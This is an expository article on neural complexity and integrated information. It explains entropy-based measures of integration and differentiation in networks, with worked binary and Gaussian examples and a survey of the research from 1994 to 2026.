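# Neural complexity and integrated information: measuring integration and differentiation in networks

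## What do integration and differentiation mean, and how are they measured in bits?

Neural complexity and integrated information measure how the parts of a network work together. These parts, or units, may be neurons, logic gates or the components of an artificial neural network. Both measures should be high when the units act differently from one another but still depend on one another as a whole. Neuroscientists devised them for the brain, neural complexity in 1994 and integrated information (written Φ, the Greek letter phi) from 2003 onwards. Integrated information later became the centre of a theory of consciousness, which remains controversial, but researchers also calculate it simply to describe how a system behaves.

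Three networks illustrate the idea. The first is the sensor chip of a digital camera. In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, Tononi (2004) imagines a chip made of one million photodiodes, each either on or off. The chip has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible states, more than enough for every frame of every film ever made. But no diode affects any other, so cutting the chip into a million separate diodes would not change how the camera performs.

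If a million units always switch on and off together, every unit depends on every other, but the network has only two states, the same number as a single unit. Real brains come closest to this in generalised seizures. Balduzzi and Tononi (2008) point out in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* that during these seizures neurons fire strongly and in synchrony while consciousness fades or disappears.

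Some areas of a waking person's cortex respond mainly to colour and others to motion or sound, yet the person sees one scene and acts as one body. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1994) began from this contrast in *A measure for brain complexity*. They wanted one number that would be high only when a system has specialised parts and also works as a unified whole.

Integration is the degree to which the parts of a system depend on one another. Differentiation means that the system has many distinct states available because its parts act differently. The 1994 paper uses the term segregation for the relative independence of small groups of units, and later authors often use segregation and differentiation side by side.

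Integration and differentiation have to be measured together, as Sarasso, Casali and colleagues (2021) explain in *Consciousness and complexity*, a review of brain measures. The extent of synchronous activity is a poor guide on its own, because the activity may repeat the same stereotyped pattern, as in a seizure or dreamless sleep. The variety of activity is also a poor guide on its own, because unconnected generators can produce as much variety as one interacting system.

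### Entropy, mutual information and total correlation

All the measures rest on entropy, the uncertainty about a variable's state. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over all possible values. With logarithms to base 2 the result is in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die log₂ 6, or about 2.59 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, since its result is seldom a surprise. The same formula works for several units at once if x stands for their joint state. Two fair coins tossed separately have four equally likely joint states and a joint entropy of 2 bits. If the second coin always copies the first, only two joint states ever occur and the joint entropy is 1 bit.

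Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

The mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits for the separate coins and 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit for the copied coin. It is the same in both directions, is never negative, and cannot exceed the entropy of either variable. X and Y can each be a group of units.

Total correlation extends the idea to any number of units. It is the sum of the units' separate entropies minus their joint entropy:

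TC = H(X₁) + H(X₂) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ)

The 1994 paper uses "integration" to mean the sum of the units' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. Many neuroscience papers still do, which invites confusion with integration as a general idea. For two units, this quantity equals their mutual information. It is zero only when all the units are independent. For N two-state units it can reach N − 1 bits, as *Network algorithmics and the emergence of information integration in cortical models* (2010) notes, because the separate entropies add up to at most N bits and the joint entropy can't be lower than the entropy of any single unit.

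Three binary units, A, B and C, show that these quantities can vary separately. In the first network, all three are independent fair coins. In the second, A is a fair coin and B and C always equal A. In the third, A and B are independent fair coins and C is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of A and B is 1, and 0 otherwise. This last network has only four joint states (000, 011, 101 and 110), each occurring a quarter of the time, so its joint entropy is 2 bits. Each unit alone still behaves like a fair coin.

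| Network of three units | Joint states that occur | Joint entropy | Mutual information within any pair | Mutual information between one unit and the other two | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 8 | 3 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Identical | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Exclusive-or | 4 | 2 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In the exclusive-or network, any two units are independent. For example, all four combinations of A and C occur equally often. But any two units together completely determine the third, so a table of correlations, which compares units two at a time, would miss the dependence.

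Joint entropy is highest for the independent network, and total correlation is highest for the identical network. The exclusive-or network ranks second on both measures, although it is the only one of the three with both several distinct states and some dependence among its units. It differs from the other two in that every pair of its units is independent but the three together are not. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman based neural complexity on this kind of difference between small and large groups. They treated the relative independence of small groups as segregation and the dependence within large groups as integration.

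### Continuous signals and the covariance matrix

Brain recordings are seldom sequences of zeros and ones. Electrodes and scanners deliver signals that vary continuously, and for these the calculation becomes simple if the signals follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, jointly across all units. The entropy of n such units is

H(X) = ½ log₂ [(2πe)ⁿ det Σ]

where Σ is the covariance matrix, a square table with each unit's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of every pair elsewhere. Its determinant, det Σ, is a single number that shrinks towards zero as the units become more strongly correlated, if their variances stay the same. Barnett, Buckley and Bullock (2010), in *A Graph Theoretic Interpretation of Neural Complexity*, write the formula with natural logarithms, which gives the answer in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

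The mutual information between two Gaussian units with correlation r is −½ log₂(1 − r²), which gives 0.21 bits when r = 0.5 and 1.20 bits when r = 0.9.

Estimating the joint entropy of twenty on-off units directly requires a recording long enough to show how often each of their 1,048,576 joint states occurs. The covariance matrix of twenty signals has only 210 distinct entries, which can be estimated from a modest recording. Using the covariance matrix also makes theory easier, because researchers can often calculate it from the connections of a model network without simulating the network.

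Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, caution that the entropy of a continuous variable is harder to interpret than that of a discrete one, because it depends on the scale of measurement. If a researcher doubles all the readings from one electrode, say by changing the unit of voltage, the entropy rises by 1 bit although nothing in the brain has changed. Mutual information and total correlation avoid this problem because the terms that depend on scale cancel.

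The other drawback is more serious for measuring integration, because a covariance matrix holds only relations between pairs. For the exclusive-or network all the covariances are zero, so the Gaussian formula gives a total correlation of 0 bits when the true value is 1 bit. A Gaussian estimate therefore cannot show whether real signals contain much dependence of this kind.

### What to measure: moments, interventions and divisions

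Two measures built from the same entropies can still give very different values for one network. Much of the disagreement comes from three choices.

The simplest difference concerns time. Neural complexity is calculated from the joint distribution of the units' activity at one moment, under the assumption that this distribution is stationary, meaning that it stays the same over time. Measures of integrated information mostly describe change, using quantities such as the time-delayed mutual information, I(X(t−τ); X(t)), which is how much knowing a system's state at one time reduces uncertainty about its state τ steps later.

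An example from Balduzzi and Tononi, in which two binary units A and B copy each other, shows how much a time delay can change mutual information. At every step, each unit takes the value the other had one step before. If all four joint states are equally likely, the units are independent at any instant, and the mutual information between them is 0 bits. But the present state of the pair fixes its next state exactly, so the time-delayed mutual information is 2 bits. Neither unit's present value gives any information about its own next value, because A's next value depends entirely on B and B's on A.

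The assumption that all four joint states are equally likely depends on whether we observe the system or intervene in it. Left to itself, the pair does not visit all four states. If both units start at 0, they stay there forever, and every entropy and mutual information is zero. If one unit starts at 0 and the other at 1, the pair alternates between two states, and the observed time-delayed mutual information is 1 bit. To get 2 bits from the same mechanism, an experimenter has to set the pair to each of its four states in turn and record what follows.

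Observation can also overstate the connection between units. If two units both copy a third, they always agree, and the mutual information between them is 1 bit. But if an experimenter sets one of them by tossing a coin, the other does not respond. Tononi therefore replaces the outputs of one part of a system with independent noise and measures how varied a response this causes in the rest. He calls the result effective information. Unlike mutual information, it has a direction. If one part drives another but the second does not affect the first, effective information is positive from the first to the second and zero from the second to the first.

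Sarasso and colleagues make a strong case in principle for intervention, which captures the states a system could enter as well as those it entered during the recording, and removes the effect of common causes. But no one can set a living brain to each of its possible states, and 159 of the 182 studies of consciousness and brain complexity in their review relied on observation. Mediano and colleagues prefer observed statistics for practical reasons, because they are available for a much wider range of systems and researchers can estimate them from real data if the process is stationary. However, a record of what a system did may reveal little about what it can do.

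The last choice arises because all of these measures divide the system into parts and calculate how much information the parts share. Neural complexity averages over many divisions, whereas integrated information takes the value at the weakest one. Suppose four units are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, A always equals B, C always equals D, and the two pairs are independent. Four units can be divided into two groups in seven ways. Four of these divisions separate one unit from the other three, and the groups share 1 bit. Two divisions split both pairs, putting A and C against B and D or A and D against B and C, and the groups share 2 bits. The remaining division separates A and B from C and D, and the groups share nothing. The average over the seven divisions is about 1.1 bits and the minimum is 0.

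This network looks fairly well integrated by the average, but by the minimum it is two separate small networks. The minimum seems to give the better description if the question is whether the four units form one system. But a single loosely attached unit can bring the minimum close to zero, however rich the interactions among all the others.

### From neural complexity to integrated information

These choices changed as the measures developed. The 1994 paper used snapshots, observed statistics and averages. Tononi and the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman then proposed that conscious experience depends on a group of neurons that is both integrated and highly differentiated, and they offered neural complexity as the way to measure this combination. Researchers still use neural complexity in its own right. *Distance-dependent connectivity in the brain facilitates high dynamical and structural complexity*,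 from December 2025, applies it to the wiring of the brain.

Tononi and Sporns introduced Φ in *Measuring information integration* (2003). Φ is measured across a system's weakest division instead of averaged over many divisions, and by intervening on the system instead of only observing it. In 2004 Tononi made Φ the basis of a theory, now known as integrated information theory, which holds that the quantity of consciousness in a system is its Φ. Calculations up to then had treated neural systems as stationary Gaussian processes and left out their change over time. In 2008 Balduzzi and Tononi introduced a version for small networks of discrete units that accounts for time and gives a separate value for each state the network enters.

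After 2008 the work split. Proponents of the theory kept to intervention and revised the definition to fit their account of consciousness more closely, publishing a third version in 2014 and a fourth, *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, in October 2023. *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* (Mayner, Marshall and Tononi, April 2026) also required a system to make alternative states available itself, so a perfectly deterministic system no longer qualifies merely because an experimenter could have put it in a different state.

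Other researchers wanted a quantity they could calculate from recordings. In *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, Barrett and Seth (2011) objected that the 2008 version works only for systems with discrete states whose next state depends only on the present one, and that such systems are unusual in biology. They proposed two replacements for time series. Other groups proposed several more, and by 2018 Mediano and colleagues had six candidate measures to compare.

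## How does the 1994 neural complexity measure work?

Neural complexity, written C_N, compares the entropy of groups of units with the entropy of the whole system. The calculation averages the entropy of all groups of each size, from single units up to the full system. If the units are independent, a group containing a quarter of them has on average a quarter of the system's entropy. If the units depend on one another, a small group has on average more than its proportional share, because dependence between the group and the rest lowers the entropy of the whole without lowering that of the group. C_N adds up this excess over all group sizes.

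### Two formulas for the same number

For a system X of n units, Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, write the measure in terms of entropies:

C_N(X) = Σ [⟨H(Xₖ)⟩ − (k/n) H(X)], for k from 1 to n

Here Xₖ stands for a group of k units, and the angle brackets mean the average over all groups of that size. A system of four units has four groups of one, six of two, four of three and one of four. The term for k = n is always zero, because the only group of that size is the whole system, so some authors stop the sum at n − 1.

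The other formula uses the mutual information between each group and all the remaining units:

C_N(X) = ½ Σ ⟨I(Xₖ; X − Xₖ)⟩, for k from 1 to n − 1

The two agree for the following reason. By definition, the mutual information between a group and the rest is H(Xₖ) + H(X − Xₖ) − H(X). Now average this over all groups of size k. As the group runs through every set of k units, the remainder runs through every set of n − k units, once each. The average mutual information is therefore

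⟨H(Xₖ)⟩ + ⟨H(Xₙ₋ₖ)⟩ − H(X)

In the entropy formula, the terms for size k and size n − k add up to ⟨H(Xₖ)⟩ + ⟨H(Xₙ₋ₖ)⟩ − H(X), because their shares of the whole entropy, k/n and (n − k)/n, sum to one. This is the average mutual information between subsets of size k and the rest of the system. Summing the mutual information over all sizes from 1 to n − 1 therefore counts every term of the entropy formula twice, and the factor of ½ corrects for that.

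C_N is never negative because mutual information is never negative. It is zero only when every group is independent of the rest, which means that all the units are independent.

C_N can also be written in terms of total correlation, as in *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information* (2024). For each group size k, this version takes k/n of the whole system's total correlation and subtracts the average total correlation within groups of that size. The result is the same because each unit belongs to a fraction k/n of the groups of size k, so the units' separate entropies cancel. This version directly shows the measure's underlying contrast between small and large groups.

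In all three formulas, a group stays connected to the rest of the system while its entropy is calculated, so correlations caused by units outside the group are included. Barnett and colleagues criticise a 2005 mathematical analysis by De Lucia and colleagues for effectively treating each group as a separate network, which would remove the dependence between groups that C_N is supposed to capture.

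### Four units worked through

The table below illustrates the calculation with four networks, each made of four on-off units (A, B, C and D) that are equally likely to be 0 or 1. In the first network, all four units are independent. In the second, all four always have the same value. The third consists of two separate pairs, and the units in each pair always have the same value. In the fourth, A and B are independent, C is their exclusive-or, and D is a copy of A.

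| Network | Mean entropy, 1 unit | Mean entropy, 2 units | Mean entropy, 3 units | Entropy of all 4 | C_N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 bits |
| Identical | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 bits |
| Two identical pairs | 1 | 1.67 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 bits |
| A, B, A-xor-B, copy of A | 1 | 1.83 | 2 | 2 | 1.83 bits |

The last network has a joint entropy of 2 bits, because A and B determine the other units. Each unit alone has an entropy of 1 bit. A and its copy have a joint entropy of 1 bit, and the other five pairs have 2 bits each, so the average over pairs is 11/6, or 1.83 bits. Any three units determine the whole system, so they have 2 bits. Shares of the 2-bit total proportional to subset size are 0.5, 1 and 1.5 bits for one, two and three units. The averages exceed these shares by 0.5, 0.83 and 0.5 bits, which add up to a neural complexity of 1.83 bits.

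The mutual-information formula gives the same answer. Each unit shares 1 bit with the other three. The four units can be split into two pairs in three ways. The pairs share 2 bits in two of these splits and 1 bit in the split that puts A and its copy together, so the average is 1.67 bits. Adding the 1 bit for single units to half of 1.67 gives 1.83 bits.

The half matters whenever n is even. Dividing four units into one and three is the same as dividing them into three and one, so a sum over sizes one to three counts that division twice but counts the division into two and two only once. *Stimulus Set Meaningfulness and Neurophysiological Differentiation* (2015), a brain-imaging study, gives the formula as a plain sum of average mutual information up to size n/2. Taken literally, that formula doubles the weight of the middle size and gives 2 bits for the four identical units instead of 1.5.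 The four networks stay in the same order, but anyone comparing values between papers has to check which formula each paper uses.

C_N can be read from a graph of mean entropy against group size, with a straight line drawn from zero to the entropy of the whole system. It is the sum of the heights of the curve above that line. For independent units the curve coincides with the line, because each added unit adds a full bit. For identical units the curve jumps to 1 bit at the first unit and then stays flat, because further units only repeat it. The curves for the other two networks rise steeply at first and then flatten, so small groups behave almost as if their members were independent, and the dependence shows up mainly in larger groups. Their curves differ only at size two, because two of the six possible pairs contain repeated units in the network of identical pairs, compared with one in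 the exclusive-or network.

*A measure for brain complexity* describes C_N as low for both completely independent and completely dependent systems, yet the four identical units score 1.5 bits, not far below the best in the table, because the example is so small. A group of k on-off units can have no more than k bits of entropy, and no more than the whole system has. If the whole system has h bits, where h is a whole number, C_N therefore can't exceed h(n − h)/2 bits. With four units, this limit is highest at h = 2, where it is 2 bits. With 100 units, it is highest at h = 50, where it is 1,250 bits, while 100 identical units score only 49.5. The limit is zero when all the units are independent and small when they all move together, so the contrast that the 1994 paper describes is clear only in larger systems.

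C_N adds up the same dependence at 99 different group sizes, so the system with 50 bits of entropy could score up to 1,250 bits. C_N is therefore not the amount of information the system holds.

### The simulated cortex of 1994

Tononi, Sporns and Edelman used the measure to ask how the anatomy of the cortex constrains its activity. They simulated cortical areas on a computer and compared different patterns of wiring. In the linear model that they analysed, each unit's activity is the weighted sum of its inputs plus its own random noise:

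X = X·C + ε

C is the connection matrix, where Cᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from unit i to unit j, and ε is Gaussian noise that is uncorrelated between units. The system receives no stimulus, so any correlation between two units comes from the connections. Because the model is linear and the noise is Gaussian, the activity is also Gaussian, and the entropy of every group of units can be calculated from the covariance matrix.

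The 1994 paper associates high C_N with four features of cortical wiring. Connections are dense, and strong local connectivity ties neighbouring cells into groups. The connections between groups are patchy, meaning that a group connects to certain other groups and skips those in between. Many connections are also reciprocal, so if one group projects to another, the other usually projects back.

Barnett and colleagues found an error in the 1994 calculation of the covariance matrix, which affects the numbers behind this result. *Neural complexity and structural connectivity* (Barnett and Buckley, 2009) discusses an ambiguity in the original Gaussian model. How the model treats time has a large effect, as a two-unit case shows.

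Suppose two units excite each other with a weight of 0.5. If X means the activity at the same moment on both sides of the equation, the two units settle together under each draw of noise. Their correlation is then 0.8 and C_N is 0.37 bits. If each state instead follows from the previous one, with fresh noise at every step, noise in one unit reaches the other one step later and returns the step after that. It never affects both units at once, so the correlation at any moment and C_N are both 0. Barnett and colleagues prefer a model in which activity changes continuously, which gives a correlation of 0.5 and a C_N of 0.10 bits. They argue that the step-by-step model is unrealistic and probably contradicts what the measure's inventors intended.

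So the values from one of these models can't be compared with the values from another, even for identical wiring. The link between wiring and complexity is on firmer ground, because Barnett and colleagues derived it again for the continuous model. When connections are weak and no unit connects to itself, they find that

C_N ≈ ((n + 1)/48) Σ (Cᵢⱼ² + Cᵢⱼ Cⱼᵢ)

in nats, where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different units. For the two units above this gives 0.09 bits, close to the exact 0.10.

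The formula shows why reciprocal connections matter. A one-way connection of weight w adds w² to the sum. Two units connected in both directions with weight w add 4w², twice as much as the same two connections would add if they joined different pairs of units. But if one unit excites the other and the other inhibits it equally strongly, the two products cancel and the pair adds nothing.

In a more precise approximation, C_N depends on the number of triangles, meaning three units where i projects to j, j projects to k, and a third connection runs between i and k in either direction. Barnett and colleagues expect longer cycles to matter too, but less as they get longer. This fits the 1994 finding about local groups, since a group of densely connected neighbours contains many reciprocal pairs and triangles.

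They illustrate the effect with units arranged in a ring, where the probability of a connection falls by a constant factor with each step of distance. In a large ring where each unit has on average two outgoing connections, there is about one reciprocal pair per unit and no triangles if almost all connections go to immediate neighbours. If the probability falls by a factor of three with each step, there is half a reciprocal pair and one triangle per unit. If connections are spread evenly around the ring, both almost disappear. When connections are weak, the most local wiring scores highest because reciprocal pairs contribute most to the score. When connections are stronger, triangles count for more, and the highest-scoring wiring can lie between fully local and evenly spread. The 1994 paper had found a similar peak using a covariance matrix in which correlation falls with distance.

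### Stimuli and recordings

The 1994 simulations left out the environment. In *A complexity measure for selective matching of signals by the brain* (1996), Tononi, Sporns and Edelman added it and defined matching complexity (C_M), which reflects how much neural complexity changes when the system receives signals from outside. C_M was low when a simulated cortical area had random internal connections, and high when they changed the connections to strengthen the same correlations within the area that the input strengthened.

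A stimulus that gives a system little information can still raise the mutual information among many of its parts if the system's connections already suit the kind of pattern in the stimulus. A positive C_M therefore shows how well the system's existing correlations fit the statistics of its surroundings, not how much information it takes in. The same stimulus can give different C_M values in two systems with the same number of units.

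In 1995, Karl Friston, a neuroscientist known for his methods of analysing brain images, worked with Tononi, Sporns and Edelman to apply the measure to neurophysiological data. This is harder than applying it to simulations, because the wiring is unknown and the covariance matrix has to be estimated from the recordings.

The 2015 brain-imaging study shows how much a calculation of C_N from data can differ from the definition. It used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which follows blood flow in the brain, to record responses to a film, a scrambled version of the film and television noise, and averaged the responses to each over 30 repetitions. It then drew two sets of 40 brain regions at random, calculated the mutual information between them, and averaged the result over 10,000 such draws.

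Averaging over repetitions keeps only the part of the response that recurs each time, so the estimate leaves out spontaneous activity, which suits a study of stimuli. But two regions that both follow the brightness of the film will share information even if they never influence each other. Every draw compares 40 regions with 40 others, so the estimate covers a single group size, whereas C_N adds up the dependence at all sizes. The estimate can therefore show how strongly large parts of the brain depend on one another, but not whether small groups are relatively independent.

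### The one-term approximation

Calculating C_N in full requires the entropy of every possible group, and the number of groups roughly doubles with each extra unit. Tononi, Edelman and Sporns (1998), in *Complexity and coherency*, introduced a shorter formula:

C(X) = H(X) − Σ H(xᵢ | X − xᵢ)

The term H(xᵢ | X − xᵢ) is the conditional entropy of unit i, meaning the uncertainty that remains about its state when the states of all the others are known. The formula subtracts every unit's conditional entropy from the entropy of the whole system, which leaves the entropy that the units share. If the units are independent, their conditional entropies add up to the entropy of the whole system, so the result is 0. If the units are identical, each conditional entropy is 0, so the result is the full entropy of 1 bit.

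This shorter formula is closely related to C_N. The conditional entropy of a unit equals the entropy of the whole system minus the entropy of the system without that unit. Substituting this into the formula gives

C(X) = n [⟨H(Xₙ₋₁)⟩ − ((n − 1)/n) H(X)]

which is n times the term for size n − 1 in the entropy formula. C(X) therefore looks at one point near the right-hand end of the curve, where groups lack a single unit, and ignores the rest. For a system of 100 units it needs only 101 entropies, those of the whole system and of the 100 groups that leave out one unit.

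The approximation gives 0 bits for the four independent units, 1 bit for the identical ones, and 2 bits for both the identical pairs and the exclusive-or network. It can't distinguish the last two because they differ only at size two. Its values are also on a different scale from C_N, so researchers can use them to rank systems but not to estimate C_N in bits.

Yaeger and colleagues used C(X) to follow the neural networks of simulated animals over many generations. Barnett and Buckley's approximation based on connection weights also takes little computation, but it requires knowing the wiring and holds only for weak coupling. C(X) can be calculated for any system whose entropies are available.

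### Searching for complex wiring

In 1994 the researchers built cortical features into their simulations and then calculated the complexity. In *Theoretical Neuroanatomy*, Sporns, Tononi and Edelman (2000) instead chose a measure and used an evolutionary algorithm to search for wiring patterns that scored high on it. The algorithm scored a population of networks, kept the best, varied their connections and scored them again. In separate searches, they selected for high entropy, high total correlation and high complexity.

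The networks selected for complexity consisted of densely connected groups with sparse but reciprocal connections between them, although the search had not specified such groups in advance. Sporns and colleagues compared these networks with maps of the connections among areas of the macaque visual cortex and of the cat cortex. The maps resembled the high-complexity networks more than they resembled the networks selected for entropy or total correlation. Activity simulated on the maps also had high complexity. Selecting networks for their responses to input or their production of output raised complexity as well.

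The search supports the 1994 association more strongly than the original simulations could, because the groups and reciprocal connections emerged from selection for complexity alone. It does not establish that evolution favoured cortical wiring for its complexity. Short connections take up less space and use less energy, so a brain that only minimised its wiring would also develop dense local groups. *Distance-dependent connectivity in the brain facilitates high dynamical and structural complexity* uses C_N to examine this question for the brain's long-range connections, asking whether a preference for short distances could bring an evolutionary benefit of its own.

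## What does neural complexity reward, and where does it mislead?

The 1994 claim that C_N is low for both complete independence and complete dependence is exact for independent units, which score zero. For dependent units, the score varies with the kind of dependence. If every unit is stuck in one state, all the entropies are zero and so is C_N. Buzzi and Zambotti (2009), in *A Probabilistic Study of Neural Complexity*, treat this frozen system as the case of complete order. But units that vary and always agree, like neurons in a seizure, are also completely dependent, and they score above zero.

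### Copies and parity

If n on-off units always have the same value, 0 half the time and 1 half the time, any group of them has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does the whole system. Any two groups that together make up the system therefore share 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. C_N is half the sum of the average shared information over group sizes 1 to n − 1, so it equals (n − 1)/2 bits.

In a network of n on-off units constrained only by a parity rule, the number of units at 1 is always even, and all joint states that satisfy the rule are equally likely. With three units, this is the exclusive-or network. Any n − 1 of the units behave like independent fair coins, and together they determine the remaining unit. A group of k units has k bits of entropy, the other n − k units have n − k bits, and the whole system has n − 1 bits. The two groups therefore share k + (n − k) − (n − 1) = 1 bit for every split, so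 C_N is again (n − 1)/2 bits.

When the units are copies, observing one reveals the state of all the others. Under the parity rule, no group smaller than the whole system contains any dependence, so a recording that missed one unit would show only noise. The *TSE Complexity* documentation page for dit, a software package that calculates information measures, gives both systems a complexity of 1.0 bit for three units, the highest value three on-off variables can reach.

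C_N can't separate the copies from the parity system because it measures how many bits are shared across each division, regardless of whether single units carry those bits or only all the units together. Separating redundancy from synergy takes other methods, but some of the difference between these two systems is visible in the terms that are added to get C_N. At group size k, the copies contribute 1 − k/n bits and the parity system k/n bits, so with ten units the single-unit term is 0.9 bits for the copies and 0.1 for the parity system. A plot of these terms against group size would distinguish the systems.

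Researchers often replace C_N with a one-term approximation, which keeps only the groups that lack a single unit. This approximation gives 1 bit for the copies and n − 1 bits for the parity system. With 100 units, the two values differ by a factor of 99, even though the systems tie on C_N.

### The ceiling

Whether (n − 1)/2 bits is low depends on how high C_N can go. For on-off units with a joint entropy of h bits, the limit is h(n − h)/2 bits. This limit comes from the highest curve that mean entropy can follow as groups grow, which Buzzi and Zambotti (2009), in *Approximate Maximizers of Intricacy Functionals*, call the ideal entropy profile. The curve rises by one bit per unit until it reaches h and then stays flat.

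If h is a whole number, the heights of the ideal profile above the straight line from zero to h add up to the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (h, h) and (n, h). That area is h(n − h)/2, which reaches its maximum of n²/8 bits at h = n/2.

Buzzi and Zambotti average the mutual information over all group sizes from 0 to n, so their quantity is 2C_N/(n + 1). They prove that for on-off units it can't exceed n·x(1 − x) bits, where x = h/n is the entropy as a share of its maximum. This is at most n/4 bits, which corresponds to a C_N of n(n + 1)/8. For 100 units, that limit on C_N is 1,262.5 bits, compared with 1,250 from the triangle, and the relative gap shrinks as n grows.

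| Units | C_N of copies or parity | Ceiling, n²/8 | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 bits | 2 bits | 75% |
| 10 | 4.5 bits | 12.5 bits | 36% |
| 100 | 49.5 bits | 1,250 bits | 4% |
| 1,000 | 499.5 bits | 125,000 bits | 0.4% |

Barnett and colleagues restate the reasoning behind the 1994 claim. In a highly integrated system, a group's total correlation is close to its proportional share of the whole system's total correlation, so the differences that C_N adds up are small. For the copies, the difference is less than 1 bit at every group size. For an ideal profile with 100 units and 50 bits of entropy, it reaches 25 bits at the middle size.

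The copies (h = 1) and the parity system (h = n − 1) both follow the ideal profile exactly, so no system with the same entropy can score higher. Their scores are low only because their entropy is so close to one end of the range. The two systems have the same complexity, and their entropies add up to n. Buzzi and Zambotti ask whether some general operation turns any system with entropy h into one with entropy n − h and the same complexity.

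### Systems near the ceiling

At intermediate entropies, systems cannot achieve the ideal profile. For four units with 2 bits of entropy, it requires every pair to be independent and also to determine the other two units. Suppose A and B are independent fair coins. The only units determined by A and B together but independent of each are their exclusive-or and its opposite. C and D would both have to be one of these, so each would reveal the other and they would not be independent. This is why the four-unit exclusive-or network scores 1.83 bits instead of 2. Buzzi and Zambotti prove that larger systems cannot achieve the ideal profile either, unless their entropy is within a fixed distance of zero or of the maximum. For on-off units, that distance is 5 bits in their proof.

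Large systems can still come close to the ceiling. Buzzi and Zambotti draw 2^(n/2) of the 2ⁿ joint states at random and have the system visit the drawn states equally often. With 20 units, this means drawing 1,024 of the 1,048,576 states. As n grows, the ratio of C_N to the ceiling almost surely tends to 1.

They also prove that groups of units behave in much the same way in every system near the ceiling. The entropy of the whole system is about half the maximum. The units in almost any group smaller than half the system behave nearly like independent coins, while almost any group larger than half nearly determines the state of the whole system. The change between the two becomes abrupt as the system grows.

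This is a very pure form of what Tononi, Sporns and Edelman asked for, with independence in small groups and dependence in large ones. But the system is defined only by a random list of permitted states, with no areas, neighbourhoods or connections. Buzzi and Zambotti leave open whether a deterministic procedure, or a "biologically reasonable" process with local rules, could build such a system.

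One of their results does support the link between C_N and specialisation. If swapping any units leaves the joint distribution unchanged, as it does for the copies and the parity system, C_N grows more slowly than n² and falls further below the maximum as n increases. A large system can therefore score near the maximum only if its units are not all interchangeable.

But a system can score high even when most of its parts are unrelated. Suppose 100 on-off units form 50 pairs, where the two units in each pair always agree and the pairs are independent of one another. A random division into two halves separates about 25 of the pairs, and each separated pair adds 1 bit of shared information. Summing over all group sizes gives a C_N of 842 bits, which is two thirds of the ceiling and 17 times the score of 100 identical units. Fifty unrelated neurons, each recorded by two electrodes, would produce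 the same figure.

C_N is high when typical halves of a system share many bits, which can happen even in a system made of fifty separate pairs. C_N is an average over divisions of the system, and almost every division cuts through many pairs. The few divisions that cut through none hardly affect the average.

### Synchrony in Gaussian systems

For on-off units, perfect agreement adds only 1 bit to each division. Continuous signals have no such limit, and Zamora-López, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain*, object that this defeats the purpose of the measure. They consider a Gaussian system of n units in which every pair has the correlation 1 − δ. When δ is very small, a group of k units and the rest share about

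½ log₂ [k(n − k)/(δn)]

bits, which grows without limit as δ approaches zero. Each time δ falls by a factor of ten, every division gains 1.66 bits, and the C_N of 100 units rises by 82 bits. Zamora-López and colleagues also calculated C_N for a random network of 100 nodes as they strengthened its connections. It rose steadily and was highest when the whole network was synchronised, a state with no segregation at all.

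The divergence occurs because the variables are continuous. A continuous signal specifies its exact copy to unlimited precision, so the two share infinitely many bits. In a real recording, each signal has its own noise, which keeps the correlations below 1 and C_N finite, but C_N still rises with synchrony. The formula is therefore unsafe for comparing brain states that differ in synchrony. It also gives different scores to copies and parity, which otherwise tie, but the difference is unhelpful. Identical signals score infinity, while a parity system of three or more units scores zero because all its covariances are zero.

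To compare wiring patterns, Barnett and colleagues recommend rescaling each network's connections so that their overall strength, measured by the largest eigenvalue of the connection matrix, is the same. Differences in C_N then reflect how the connections are arranged, not their total strength. This doesn't help when the networks actually differ in strength.

Zamora-López and colleagues propose a different measure, functional complexity. They sort the correlations between all pairs of units into m equal bins from 0 to 1 and compare the share of pairs in each bin, p, with the even share 1/m:

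C = 1 − (m/(2(m − 1))) Σ |p − 1/m|

The measure is 0 if all the correlations fall into one bin, as they do for independent or fully synchronised units, and 1 if they spread evenly over the bins. It takes little computation and, unlike three alternatives tested with it, hardly depends on the number of bins.

They applied it to maps of the 275 connected neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and of 53 cortical areas in the cat, 85 in the macaque and 76 in the human. For each map they estimated the correlations at increasing connection strength, then compared the peak with that of randomised networks. Some of these networks kept the map's densely connected modules but lost its hubs, the nodes with the most connections, while others kept the hubs but lost the modules. All four maps peaked higher than their randomised versions. Removing the connections among the hubs lowered the peak by between 1.5%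 and 4.8%. But in the human map, 22% of random removals of the same size lowered the peak more, so the human result is weak.

Functional complexity avoids the divergence, but it depends only on pairwise correlations, so a parity system scores 0, just like independent units. It can also be positive for a disconnected system. If the units form two large halves that never interact, and the correlations within each half are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the measure is about 0.5.

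### Which wiring scores highest

Sporns and colleagues found cortex-like patterns when they searched for networks with high C_N, which suggests that such wiring maximises it. If C_N measures a balance between segregation and integration, it should also peak somewhere between purely local and purely random wiring. Small-world networks fall in this range, since most of their connections are local but a few long ones keep every unit within a few steps of every other.

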